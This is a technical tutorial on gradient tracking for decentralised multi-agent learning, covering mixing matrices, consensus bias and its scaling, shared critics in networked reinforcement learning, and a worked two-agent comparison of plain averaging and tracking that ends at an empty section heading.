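# Gradient tracking in decentralised multi-agent learning

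## Networked agents and the parameters they share

Gradient tracking is a method for training several learning agents together without a central server. Each agent has its own data or earns its own rewards, and it exchanges messages only with its neighbours on a communication graph. In plain averaging, the simplest way to train these agents, each agent averages its parameters with those of its neighbours and then takes a step along its own gradient. If the agents' objectives differ and the step size is fixed, the agents settle a little away from the best common parameters, an error called consensus bias. Gradient tracking corrects this error by giving each agent a running estimate of the network's average gradient, called a tracker, which the agent follows instead of its own gradient.

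Gradient tracking was developed in distributed optimisation, where engineers wanted sensors, servers or robots to solve one problem jointly. Researchers have since applied it to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error, but the case for it there is less settled. Whether it helps depends first on whether the agents have a common parameter to find, and only then on noise and step sizes. If they do not, as in some multi-agent problems, a better way of reaching agreement only makes them converge on a wrong answer faster.

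### One objective, many copies

A central server would simplify coordination. *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization* (Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat, 2017) describes a master-worker arrangement in which one node holds the parameters, sends them out, collects a gradient from each worker and averages the gradients. That node becomes a bottleneck as the network grows, and if it fails, everything stops. Connecting every agent to every other removes the server, but the number of messages then grows with the square of the number of agents. Communicating only with neighbours avoids both problems, and may be the only option with low-power radios, but no agent then has access to the whole objective.

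That objective is the average of $n$ local objectives:

$$\min_x\; f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x).$$

Only agent $i$ can evaluate $f_i$ or its gradient. For a sensor, $f_i$ might measure how poorly the parameters $x$ fit its own reading. For a server holding a slice of a training set, $f_i$ is the loss on that slice. Nedić and colleagues also give the example of robots choosing where and when to meet, where $x$ encodes the place and time and $f_i(x)$ is the energy robot $i$ would use to get there.

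With no server to hold $x$, every agent keeps its own copy $x_i$, and the problem becomes

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1=x_2=\dots=x_n.$$

Only the agreement constraint links the agents' problems. Without it, three agents minimising $f_1=\tfrac12x^2$, $f_2=\tfrac12(x-3)^2$ and $f_3=\tfrac12(x-9)^2$ would settle at 0, 3 and 9. With it, the optimum is 4, where the local gradients are 4, 1 and −5. These sum to zero, although none of them is zero.

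In general, the agents have to average while they learn, rather than train separately and average once at the end. Averaging once works in this example because the functions have equal curvature, so the common optimum, 4, is the mean of the separate optima 0, 3 and 9. Doubling $f_3$ to $(x-9)^2$ leaves the separate optima unchanged but moves the common optimum to 5.25.

### The mixing matrix and the spectral gap

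The agents average their values using a mixing matrix $W$. Its entry $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s value, and it is zero if the two have no link. One round of averaging replaces agent $i$'s value $x_i$ with $\sum_j w_{ij}x_j$. If $x_i$ is a vector, such as the parameters of a neural network, the same rule applies to each coordinate.

The rows of $W$ must sum to one, so that averaging does not change the parameters of agents that already agree. Its columns must also sum to one, so that averaging preserves the network average. *LoDAdaC* (2026), a paper on decentralised training with compressed messages, uses the row condition to express the agreement constraint in terms of $W$. On a connected network with suitable weights, the agents' copies of the parameters are equal exactly when a round of averaging leaves them all unchanged.

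Suppose the three agents stand in a line, with agent 2 in the middle, and start from 0, 3 and 9. A common choice is Metropolis weights, which Chen, Michelusi and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints*, define as $w_{ij}=1/(1+\max\{d_i,d_j\})$ for linked agents, where $d_i$ is agent $i$'s number of neighbours. Each agent keeps the remaining weight for itself. For the line this gives

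$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&1/3&0\\1/3&1/3&1/3\\0&1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 4 | 5.33 | 4 |

The average stays at 4 throughout, and from the first round on, the distance from it shrinks by a third each time.

If each agent instead weights itself and its neighbours equally, the rows still sum to one but the columns do not, because agent 2 appears in three averages and the others in two. The agents still agree eventually, but on 3.86 instead of 4, because agent 2 counts for three sevenths of the result. An optimiser built on these weights would favour agent 2's objective, and the agents' perfect consensus would not reveal the bias. Equal weights avoid this bias when all agents have the same number of neighbours.

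Even correct row and column sums do not guarantee convergence. Chen and colleagues give the example of two agents that swap values at every round. The sums are correct and the average never changes, but the agents never agree. A condition on the eigenvalues of $W$ rules this out. One eigenvalue is always 1 and corresponds to agreement. Let $\lambda$ be the largest absolute value among the rest. For a symmetric $W$, one round multiplies the disagreement by at most $\lambda$, so repeated averaging converges when $\lambda<1$. The swap has an eigenvalue of −1, so $\lambda=1$. In the line of three, $\lambda=2/3$.

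The difference $1-\lambda$ is the spectral gap, which *Exact Decentralized Optimization via Explicit $\ell_1$ Consensus Penalties* (2025) describes as a measure of how quickly information diffuses through the network. To cut disagreement by a factor of 100, the line of three agents needs at most 12 rounds, while a line of ten with the same kind of weights ($\lambda\approx0.967$) can need 139 and a line of twenty can need 559. If all agents communicate directly with each other, Metropolis weights produce the exact average in one round. Much of the later discussion of step sizes and convergence depends on the spectral gap.

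### As much reinforcement learning as the problem needs

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$. The policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, with parameters $\theta$ that the agent can adjust. The return $J(\theta)$ is the long-run reward under that policy, either an average per step or a sum in which a discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. Agents maximise returns, so a local return $J_i$ enters the minimisation problem above as $f_i=-J_i$.

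A critic is a learned function that predicts future reward, from a state, $V(s)$, or from a state and an action, $Q(s,a)$. It learns from its own inconsistency. The temporal-difference error, in the form that Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning Federated Learning*, give, is

$$\delta = r+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

Say the critic predicted a value of 10, the agent then earned a reward of 2, and the next state has a predicted value of 12. With $\gamma=0.9$, the error is $2 + 0.9 \times 12 - 10 = 2.8$. The old prediction was too low, so the critic raises it by a fraction of 2.8.

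The policy gradient says how to change the policy:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\big].$$

The policy update makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that the critic expects to follow it. Methods that learn a policy and a critic together are called actor-critic methods. Both updates use sampled experience, so a lucky episode can push them in the wrong direction. This gradient noise, with variance $\sigma^2$, is usually far larger than in ordinary supervised learning, and it is the main reason to doubt that a correction as fine as gradient tracking will have a visible effect on results.

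So far, $x$ could stand for the critic's weights, the policy's weights, or part of either. The agreement constraint is natural for some of these choices and harmful for others.

### A shared critic with separate policies

*Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) presents the clearest case for agreement. The agents act in one environment and observe the full state and everyone's actions, but each sees only its own reward. Each agent has its own policy, with parameters $\theta_i$, and the goal is to maximise the team-average reward.

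Zhang and colleagues proved that the gradient of the team's return with respect to $\theta_i$ is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $a$ is the joint action of all agents. Agent $i$ can compute the first factor alone. The difficulty is $Q$, which must predict the average of everybody's rewards. Suppose an action earns agent 1 a reward of 4 and costs two teammates 3 each. A critic trained on agent 1's rewards would recommend the action, although the team average is −2/3.

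So the agents share the critic. Agent $i$ keeps a copy $x_i$ of its parameters, makes a temporal-difference step with its private reward, sends the result to its neighbours and averages:

$$\tilde x_i=x_i+\alpha\,\delta_i\,\nabla Q(s,a;x_i),\qquad x_i\leftarrow\sum_j w_{ij}\,\tilde x_j.$$

The reward enters $\delta_i$ linearly, so once the agents' copies of the parameters are close together, averaging their updates has the same effect as a single update with the average reward. The agents never send their rewards or policies over the network.

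Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy and a critic that is linear in given features, every agent's copy of the critic converges to the one that temporal-difference learning would find using the team-average reward. The policies then converge to points near a local optimum of the return, and the distance depends on how well the features can represent $Q$. The proof uses step sizes that shrink towards zero, with the policy changing more slowly than the critic. Shrinking steps also make the consensus bias fade, so the original algorithm did not need a tracker. A tracker becomes of interest when the step size is fixed.

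The fit with the optimisation problem is imperfect. Zhang and colleagues note that the temporal-difference direction is not the gradient of any well-defined objective. The agents also share an environment, so each agent's expected return changes as the others learn. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) lists this non-stationarity among the main obstacles to theory in the field. Guarantees for a fixed set of functions $f_i$ therefore do not carry over automatically.

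Results with deep networks are mixed. In *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents*, a course project at ETH Zurich, Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler (2025) added critic averaging to a deep actor-critic method and tested it on teams of 2 to 10 simulated agents that had to cover landmarks without colliding. The networked versions did no better than agents that trained without communicating. With ten agents, replacing each critic with the neighbourhood average was unstable, but the gentler method of penalising the distance between critics was stable.

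However, this is poor evidence against sharing a critic, and the instability is the more useful finding. All agents in that task received the same reward, so averaging had no private rewards to spread. Each critic also saw only its own agent's observations, whereas the 2018 method assumes that every agent sees the full state.

### One policy for several environments

Sometimes the policy itself is the common parameter. In *A Decentralized Policy Gradient Approach to Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Doan and colleagues (2020) placed each agent in a different environment and looked for one policy that performs well across all of them. The agents do not affect each other, $f_i$ is the negative return in environment $i$, and the problem has the form of the opening equation. *Natural Policy Gradient and Actor Critic Methods for Constrained Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives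 the practical motive, which is that the environments may be physically apart, with no server to gather their data.

Zeng and colleagues used plain averaging of policy parameters. Whether this helped depended on how the environments were related. If the environments share no states and the policy is a table with a separate entry for each state, the problem splits into independent pieces and communication has no benefit. If the environments overlap, the tasks can help or obstruct each other. In small grid worlds with four environments, the common policy reached every goal when the tasks were compatible. It also did so when one task's goal was an obstacle in another, because a route existed that satisfied both. When two tasks each had their goal where the other had its obstacle, the agents solved only three of the four tasks, the most that any single policy could solve.

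With neural networks, the same method performed best in one domain but not in another. The drone scores below are average distances flown in simulated indoor spaces before a collision, and the Atari scores are average returns with rewards clipped to +1 or −1.

| Environment | Policy trained there alone | Common policy |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, space 0 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| Drone, space 1 | 55.4 | 67.9 |
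| Drone, space 2 | 21.1 | 40.5 |
| Drone, space 3 | 40.1 | 61.8 |
| Breakout | 26.3 | 19.8 |
| Space Invaders | 28.7 | 26.1 |
| Pong | 19.3 | 10.3 |

A specialist trained to its true optimum cannot do worse than the common policy in its own environment, so the drone specialists must not have reached theirs. Zeng and colleagues attribute the common policy's advantage to visual features that the four spaces share. The common policy also learned from four agents' experience, while each specialist learned from only one agent's, which may account for part of the gain. In the Atari games they saw little correlation between tasks, and requiring the agents to agree on one policy lowered performance in every game, cutting the score in Pong by about half. The common policy could still play all three games, which none of the specialists could.

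This arrangement suits gradient tracking best of those described here. The agents have a real common parameter, their local gradients differ because their environments do, and plain averaging leaves a bias that a tracker can in principle remove. But a tracker would only have brought the Atari agents closer to the best compromise, without making that compromise any better.

### Identical agents

Agents with the same observations and actions can often share one set of policy weights. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) recommends sharing weights when interactions between agents are simple, because every agent's experience trains the same network and the effective batch size grows with the number of agents. In the ideal case of independent samples, averaging $n$ sampled gradients cuts the variance from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/n$.

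That benefit comes from averaging alone. If the agents also face the same distribution of situations, their local objectives are the same function, so all the local gradients vanish at the common optimum and there is no consensus bias to correct. A tracker would then add messages but little benefit. Identical machines can still have different local objectives, as the four drones would even if they were the same model, because their buildings differed.

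The drawback of shared weights is that all agents do the same thing when given the same input. The usual remedy is to add an identifier for each agent to its observations, so that one network can learn several roles and agents with the same parameters can behave differently.

### Agents that should differ

In other problems, the failure is that all agents behave the same way. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) worked out when this happens in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. An inner function turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score, and an outer function combines the task scores into the team's reward. They compared the best reward a team can reach when its members can divide their effort differently with the best it can reach when they must all divide it identically.

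In an example with two agents and two tasks, a task's score is the largest effort that any one agent puts into it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. Two specialists score 1 on each task, for a reward of 1. Two identical agents do best by splitting their effort equally between the tasks, for a reward of 0.5. If a task's score is instead the average effort, specialists and identical agents both reach 0.5, so specialists have no advantage unless each agent must put all its effort into one task.

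In the general case, whether a team gains from differences between its agents depends on the curvature of the inner function. If the function rises when effort on a task becomes more unequal across agents, the team gains when its agents behave differently, provided that a higher score on any task always helps and that the best uniform plan does not put every agent on a single task. The team gains nothing if the function rises when effort becomes more equal. Amir and colleagues also found this pattern in learned policies, first in matrix games and then in simulated tag, football and goal capture. The gain shrank to zero as the agents' observations became richer, because identical networks then had enough information to behave differently.

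In the gradient-tracking literature, heterogeneity means that local gradients differ at the same parameters, not that agents need to behave differently. Gradient tracking is designed to handle differing gradients. If agents need to behave differently but their observations do not distinguish them, requiring them to share parameters is the wrong constraint, and gradient tracking will enforce it more precisely.

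Parameter sharing can also be partial. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how different agents are, lets only similar ones share parameters, and repeats the measurement during training so that the groups can change. Other methods share some layers of a neural network and keep the rest separate for each agent. Either approach would work over a communication graph, as long as the agents that share parameters are connected, directly or through other agents, by links that carry those parameters.

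### Sharing rewards instead of parameters

If agents lack only knowledge of the team's reward, they can average the rewards themselves. *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* (Oh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for wireless devices that share a channel and must each decide when to transmit, since simultaneous transmissions collide. At every learning step, the devices run several rounds of averaging on their current rewards, one number per device. Each device then uses the result to train its own critic and policy. Because the devices don't keep copies of a shared parameter, there is no shared gradient for a tracker to estimate.

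Sharing rewards instead of critic parameters makes each message smaller, since a critic may have thousands of parameters, but it reduces total communication more reliably when the critic is large and the required accuracy is modest. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, Oh and colleagues' method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ scalar exchanges, against $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ for an earlier method that shares a critic with $d$ parameters. Ignoring constants, with $d=1000$, that is 100 exchanges against about 2,300 at $\epsilon=0.1$, but 10,000 against about 4,600 at $\epsilon=0.01$.

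In a simulation with four devices, the method reached a throughput of 57.7 Mbit/s, against 58.1 for a version with a central critic and 50.0 for the best conventional protocol. The gap to the central critic is well within the noise. The comparison did not include the same learner with the reward exchange switched off, so it does not establish how much the exchange contributed. The theoretical support is also limited, because the bound on the critic's error requires the number of averaging rounds to grow with the length of training, and the simulation used three. In the first round each device sends its neighbours its raw reward, which stays private in the shared-critic method of Zhang and colleagues.

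## Measuring the error left by plain averaging

For agent $i$, one step of plain averaging is

$$x_i^{+}=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j-\alpha\,\nabla f_i(x_i).$$

Here $x_i^{+}$ is the new value and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient depends only on the agent's old parameters, so the agent can compute it while its neighbours' messages are still arriving.

Suppose every agent starts at the common optimum $x^\star$. Averaging identical copies changes nothing, so agent $i$ moves to $x^\star-\alpha\nabla f_i(x^\star)$. The local gradients must sum to zero at $x^\star$, but any agent whose own gradient is nonzero there moves away. In the line of three agents, the optimum is 4 and the local gradients there are 4, 1 and −5, so one step with $\alpha=0.1$ takes the agents to 3.6, 3.9 and 4.5. The optimum is therefore not a fixed point of the update. The resulting error is the consensus bias, which Khan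 (2021), in *Distributed ML*, calls the local-versus-global dissimilarity bias.

The agents settle where the pull of averaging balances the gradient steps. Yuan, Ling and Yin (2013), in *On the Convergence of Decentralized Gradient Descent*, showed that for a symmetric $W$ the update is ordinary gradient descent on a different objective. Up to a constant factor, that objective is

$$\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\frac{1}{4\alpha}\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2.$$

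Plain averaging replaces the agreement constraint with a penalty on disagreement, weighted by $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. A smaller step size increases the penalty, but no finite penalty forces full agreement when the agents' objectives conflict. Running the algorithm for longer does not remove this error, because the algorithm converges to the solution of the penalised problem rather than the original one.

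### Two agents with different curvatures

Take $f_1=\tfrac12x^2$ and $f_2=\tfrac32(x-4)^2$, with gradients $x$ and $3(x-4)$. The common optimum is 3, where the gradients are 3 and −3. Each agent gives itself a weight of 0.75 and the other 0.25, so $\lambda=0.5$. At rest,

$$x_1=0.75x_1+0.25x_2-\alpha x_1,\qquad x_2=0.25x_1+0.75x_2-3\alpha(x_2-4).$$

Adding the two equations cancels the averaging terms and leaves $x_1+3(x_2-4)=0$. Substituting this back gives

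$$x_1=\frac{3}{1+3\alpha},\qquad x_2=\frac{3(1+4\alpha)}{1+3\alpha}.$$

| Step size | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Average | Steps to get 100 times closer to rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.31 | 3.23 | 2.77 | about 23 |
| 0.05 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 2.87 | about 46 |
| 0.01 | 2.91 | 3.03 | 2.97 | about 230 |

Each agent ends up between the common optimum and its own, which is 0 for agent 1 and 4 for agent 2. The average of their positions also misses the common optimum, because the agents stop when their gradients, each taken at a different position, sum to zero. Agent 2's gradient changes three times as fast as agent 1's, so at $\alpha=0.1$ agent 2 ends up 0.23 from the common optimum and agent 1 ends up 0.69 away.

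This second error disappears when the curvatures are equal. If $f_2=\tfrac12(x-4)^2$, the common optimum is 2, and at $\alpha=0.1$ the agents settle at 1.67 and 2.33, which average to exactly 2. The agents' average also equals the optimum for any number of quadratic objectives with equal curvature, so one round of exact averaging at the end of training would remove the whole error.

Wu and Sun (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Local Updates for Decentralized Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, distinguish differences in the curvature of local objectives, which they call second-order heterogeneity, from differences in their gradients. They also note that plain averaging with a fixed step size can converge exactly if the local objectives share a minimiser, even if they otherwise differ. Models with enough parameters to fit every agent's data perfectly come close to this case.

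### How the bias scales

*A tight bound on the stepsize of the decentralized gradient descent*, a paper from 2023, credits Nedić and Ozdaglar with the early result that plain averaging brings the cost to within order $\alpha$ of its optimum. For strongly convex problems, Yuan and colleagues bounded the distance of each agent's own parameters from the optimum by a multiple of $\alpha/(1-\lambda)$. Chen and colleagues give a version that includes heterogeneity. Once the effect of the starting point has died away, their bound is

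$$\frac1n\sum_i\|x_i-x^\star\|^2\le\frac{8\alpha^2\kappa^2\zeta^2}{(1-\lambda_2)^2},\qquad \zeta^2=\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla f_i(x^\star)\|^2.$$

The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, and $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of $W$, which equals $\lambda$ unless a negative eigenvalue is larger in absolute value. Taking square roots gives a bound on the distance that is proportional to the step size and to the typical local gradient at the optimum, and inversely proportional to the spectral gap. The gap for the line of twenty agents is about 40 times smaller than for the line of three, so the same guarantee requires a step size about 40 times smaller.

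The bound predicts how the error changes better than it predicts the error's size. In the two-agent example at $\alpha=0.1$, it allows a typical distance of 5.1, while the actual one is 0.52. But its scaling is accurate. Cutting the weight between the agents from 0.25 to 0.025 shrinks the spectral gap tenfold and moves the agents to 0.75 and 3.75, close to their private optima. Then reducing the step size to 0.01 returns them to 2.31 and 3.23.

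On larger networks, the error also depends on where the differing agents are. *Beyond spectral gap (extended)* (2023) shows that the inverse dependence on the spectral gap is a worst case, and that some patterns of heterogeneity leave little bias even on a poorly connected graph. For example, twenty agents with equal curvatures could form a ring with Metropolis weights, where half have gradient $g$ at the optimum and half have $-g$. If the two kinds alternate, each agent settles about $0.75\alpha g$ from the optimum for small $\alpha$. If each kind occupies one half of the ring, the farthest agents settle about $37.5\alpha g$ away, fifty times as far, although the spectral gap is the same.

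### Shrinking the step size

A step size that falls towards zero removes the bias, because the penalty on disagreement grows without limit. With exact gradients and steps proportional to $1/t$, Chen and colleagues give a squared error of order $1/t^2$, so the error falls as $1/t$. Each further decimal place of accuracy takes ten times as many steps in total. An unbiased method with a fixed step size needs only a constant number of extra steps for each decimal place.

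Choosing a tiny fixed step size from the start takes no fewer steps. According to *Tight Analysis of Decentralized SGD* (Versini, Mangold and Dieuleveut, 2026), if heterogeneity is what limits accuracy, the number of steps needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ this way grows as $\epsilon^{-1}\log(1/\epsilon)$.

This argument against shrinking the step size is weaker when gradients are sampled, because gradient noise is itself a reason to shrink it. In reinforcement learning, however, there is also a reason to keep it fixed, because the critic's target changes as the policies change during training, and a critic with a step size near zero cannot track those changes.

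### Checking for the bias in practice

It is worth checking that the columns of $W$ sum to one before looking for consensus bias, because unequal column sums cause a bias that neither smaller steps nor more averaging removes.

The most direct test is to give all agents the same averaged parameters and compare the gradients they compute there. In the two-agent example at $\alpha=0.1$, the average is 2.77 and the gradients there are 2.77 and −3.69. The difference between them shows heterogeneity, and their mean is −0.46 rather than zero, so 2.77 is not the optimum. Logging each agent's gradient at its own parameters would not show this error, because those gradients are 2.31 and −2.31, which cancel exactly.

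Multiplying the typical deviation from the mean gradient by $\alpha/(1-\lambda)$ gives a rough upper bound on how far the agents will be from their average. Here the bound is $3.23\times0.1/0.5\approx0.65$, and the true value is 0.46. If the bound is too small to affect performance, the disagreement is not worth correcting. When gradients are sampled, comparing them across agents requires large batches. Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues (2026), in *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning*, point out that noise alone makes local gradients differ, even when all agents draw from the same data. A difference between two agents is evidence of heterogeneity only if it clearly exceeds the difference between two batches from the same agent.

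A second test is to halve the step size and continue from the end of the first run. Versini and colleagues showed that the bias is proportional to the step size when steps are small, so it should roughly halve. In the example, the error of the average falls from 0.23 to 0.13. Doubling the second result and subtracting the first gives 2.97, which is closer to 3 than either result. Versini and colleagues used this extrapolation in an experiment with twelve agents in four loosely linked clusters, and it cut the error from about $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$. The method requires a second run but no tracker. It is risky with neural networks because the two runs may approach different solutions.

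Improvement after halving does not prove that heterogeneity was the cause, since smaller steps also reduce the effects of noise. Adding averaging rounds between gradient steps separates the two better, because to a first approximation the noise effects that Versini and colleagues derive do not depend on the network. However, the result depends on the order of operations. The update at the start of this section averages first and then applies the gradient. The shared-critic method of Zhang and colleagues takes the gradient step first and averages the result. For the two agents at $\alpha=0.1$, the network average settles as follows:

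| Averaging rounds per gradient step | Averaging first | Gradient step first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 2.95 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 2.98 |
| Exact average | 2.87 | 3.00 |

When averaging comes first, each agent computes its next gradient at a point that its own last step has moved away from the average, so even exact averaging leaves an error. If extra rounds of averaging barely change the error, that result is therefore more informative when the gradient step comes first. It then suggests that the agents' objectives differ little or that the network already mixes quickly enough. Palmieri and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on several networks. The network made almost no difference to learning when all agents had similarly distributed data, but its size and connectivity mattered when the data were unevenly distributed.

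### Where heterogeneity comes from in reinforcement learning

Agents that act in one environment but earn private rewards have heterogeneous objectives, though for a critic this is a mild form. Doan, Maguluri and Romberg (2019), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Distributed TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation*, studied agents that jointly estimate the value of fixed policies with a linear critic. The best common parameters solve

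$$A\,x^\star=\frac1n\sum_i b_i.$$

The agents share the states they visit, so the matrix $A$ is the same for all of them, and only the vector $b_i$ depends on agent $i$'s rewards. This is the equal-curvature case, so a fixed step size biases the individual copies but not their average. That bias still matters during training if each agent improves its policy with its own critic, because the critic gives too much weight to the agent's own reward.

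Policy parameters do not have this protection. According to *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (2025), when agents share dynamics and differ only in rewards, their problem is equivalent to a single problem with the average reward. This gives them a well-defined common goal, but their local returns can still curve differently as functions of the policy parameters, and plain averaging can bias the average policy too.

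Different dynamics also change the matrix $A$. In *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents*, Mangold, Berthier and Moulines (2025) measured the two sources separately for SARSA, a method that learns the value of actions under the current policy. In their setting, a server averages the agents' parameters exactly, but only after each agent has taken many steps alone, so the agents drift apart because of these local steps rather than slow mixing. The heterogeneity term in their error bound vanishes when the transition probabilities match, even if the rewards differ. In a test with two random ten-state environments, the bias was small with 100 local steps between averages and large with 10,000.

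*Finite-Time Analysis of On-Policy Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that collaboration can become counterproductive when environments differ greatly, which can be a reason not to share parameters at all. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (2022) proves that two methods that average value functions or policies across environments converge to suboptimal solutions, with a loss that depends on how much the dynamics differ. As in the Atari games, part of such a loss can come from sharing parameters rather than from consensus bias.

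Even in identical environments, agents may visit different states because they start in different places or explore differently. A critic with few parameters cannot fit every state's value exactly, so the best-fitting parameters differ between agents. If the critic can represent the true values everywhere, and the agents share rewards, dynamics and the policy they evaluate, the same parameters fit every agent's data and the bias disappears. Communication can still help an agent estimate the values of states it never visits.

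Agents with the same reward and similar data may therefore have little bias to correct, whatever network connects them. Mangold and colleagues also trained neural networks on identical copies of one task, balancing a pole on a cart. Agents that averaged their parameters learned faster and more stably than a single agent, as long as they did not take too many local steps between averages. Since the environments were identical, this gain came from pooling experience. When the agents took too many local steps, rewards dropped just after each average, so such a drop does not by itself show that the agents' objectives differ.

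## Adding the tracker, step by step

If each agent followed the average of all the local gradients instead of its own, it would stay at the common optimum, where that average is zero. Nedić, Olshevsky and Shi (2016), in *Achieving Geometric Convergence for Distributed Optimization over Time-Varying Graphs*, note that computing the exact average at every step would require a central server, which these networks lack. In gradient tracking, each agent instead follows its tracker $y_i$, which it corrects at every step.

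### The update

Written for all agents at once, the algorithm is

$$x^{+}=Wx-\alpha y,\qquad y^{+}=Wy+\nabla f(x^{+})-\nabla f(x).$$

Here $\nabla f(x)$ stands for the list of local gradients $\nabla f_i(x_i)$, each taken at that agent's own parameters. The parameters can start anywhere, but each tracker has to start at the agent's local gradient, $y_i=\nabla f_i(x_i)$. In one step, agent $i$ does the following:

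1. It sends $x_i$ and $y_i$ to its neighbours and receives theirs.
2. It averages the parameters and subtracts $\alpha y_i$, which gives $x_i^{+}$.
3. It computes its local gradient at $x_i^{+}$.
4. It averages the trackers and adds the change in its own gradient since the last step, which gives $y_i^{+}$.

An agent computes one gradient per step with either plain averaging or gradient tracking. Tracking also requires it to send two vectors instead of one, and to store its tracker and its last gradient.

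### Why the trackers average to the right value

The columns of $W$ sum to one, so averaging the trackers with each other leaves their mean $\bar y$ unchanged. Only the gradient differences move it:

$$\bar y^{+}=\bar y+\frac1n\sum_i\nabla f_i(x_i^{+})-\frac1n\sum_i\nabla f_i(x_i).$$

The mean tracker and the mean local gradient therefore change by the same amount at every step. Since they start equal, they stay equal. A single tracker can be far from the mean local gradient, but the trackers' errors sum to zero.

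The trackers' starting values matter because the update never corrects an error in their mean. Take the two agents of the last section, with gradients $x$ and $3(x-4)$, and start both their parameters and their trackers at 0. The first step leaves the parameters unchanged, so the gradients do not change and the trackers stay at 0. The agents agree on 0 forever, although the optimum is 3. Khan (2020), in *Decentralized Stochastic Non-convex Optimization*, also starts the trackers at zero, but sets the "previous" gradient to zero as well, so the first correction adds the whole local gradient.

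### Where the algorithm can come to rest

Suppose $x$ and $y$ have stopped changing. The gradient difference is then zero, and the tracker equation becomes $y=Wy$. On a connected network, all trackers must therefore have the same value $c$. Averaging the parameter equation over the agents gives $\bar x=\bar x-\alpha c$, so $c=0$. The parameter equation then reduces to $x=Wx$, which means that the agents agree. Because the mean local gradient equals the mean tracker, it is also zero at the parameters they agree on.

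Conversely, if the agents agree on such a point and their trackers are zero, nothing changes at the next step. The step size $\alpha$ does not appear in these conditions, so under tracking it affects only whether and how fast the agents reach such a point, whereas under plain averaging a larger $\alpha$ moves the point where they settle.

The argument uses the column sums of $W$ for the trackers and the row sums for the parameters, so the two averages can use different weights. Khan describes an algorithm called AB that has a separate matrix for each and also works on networks with one-way links.

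The tracker does not change how the network average responds to the local gradients. Under both methods it moves by

$$\bar x^{+}=\bar x-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i\nabla f_i(x_i).$$

With plain averaging, the agents compute their local gradients at different points, so the gradients can cancel away from the optimum. With tracking, the agents come together at a single point, and the mean of their local gradients becomes the gradient of $f$ there.

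### The two agents again

Start both agents at 0 with $\alpha=0.1$ and the same weights as before. In each cell below, agent 1 comes first.

| Step | Parameters | Local gradients | Trackers | Mean gradient | Mean tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −12 | 0, −12 | −6 | −6 |
| 1 | 0, 1.2 | 0, −8.4 | −3, −5.4 | −4.2 | −4.2 |
| 2 | 0.6, 1.44 | 0.6, −7.68 | −3, −4.08 | −3.54 | −3.54 |
| 3 | 1.11, 1.64 | 1.11, −7.09 | −2.76, −3.22 | −2.99 | −2.99 |
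| 10 | 2.68, 2.61 | 2.68, −4.16 | −0.92, −0.56 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| 20 | 2.98, 2.96 | 2.98, −3.12 | −0.10, −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

Agent 1 starts at its private optimum, so its gradient and tracker are zero and it does not move in the first step. One round of averaging then gives it a quarter of agent 2's tracker, −3, and from the second step on it moves towards the common optimum. By step 10 its own gradient is 2.68, which alone would move it back towards 0, but its tracker is −0.92, so it keeps moving up.

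Both methods take the network average to 0.6 after one step and 1.02 after two. They differ from the third step on, because by then the agents are in different places.

Over a long run, the error under tracking shrinks by about 22% a step, though slightly more slowly at first, so it takes about 18 steps to fall by a factor of 100. Plain averaging takes about 23 steps to get 100 times closer to its resting point, which is the wrong one. A central server running gradient descent on $f$ with the same step size would shrink the error by 20% a step, so in this small example working without a server takes no extra steps.

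The local gradients approach 3 and −3, whereas the trackers go to zero. In *Harnessing Smoothness to Accelerate Distributed Optimization*, Qu and Li (2016) suggest using the trackers as a stopping criterion, like the gradient norm in ordinary gradient descent.

### Dynamic average consensus

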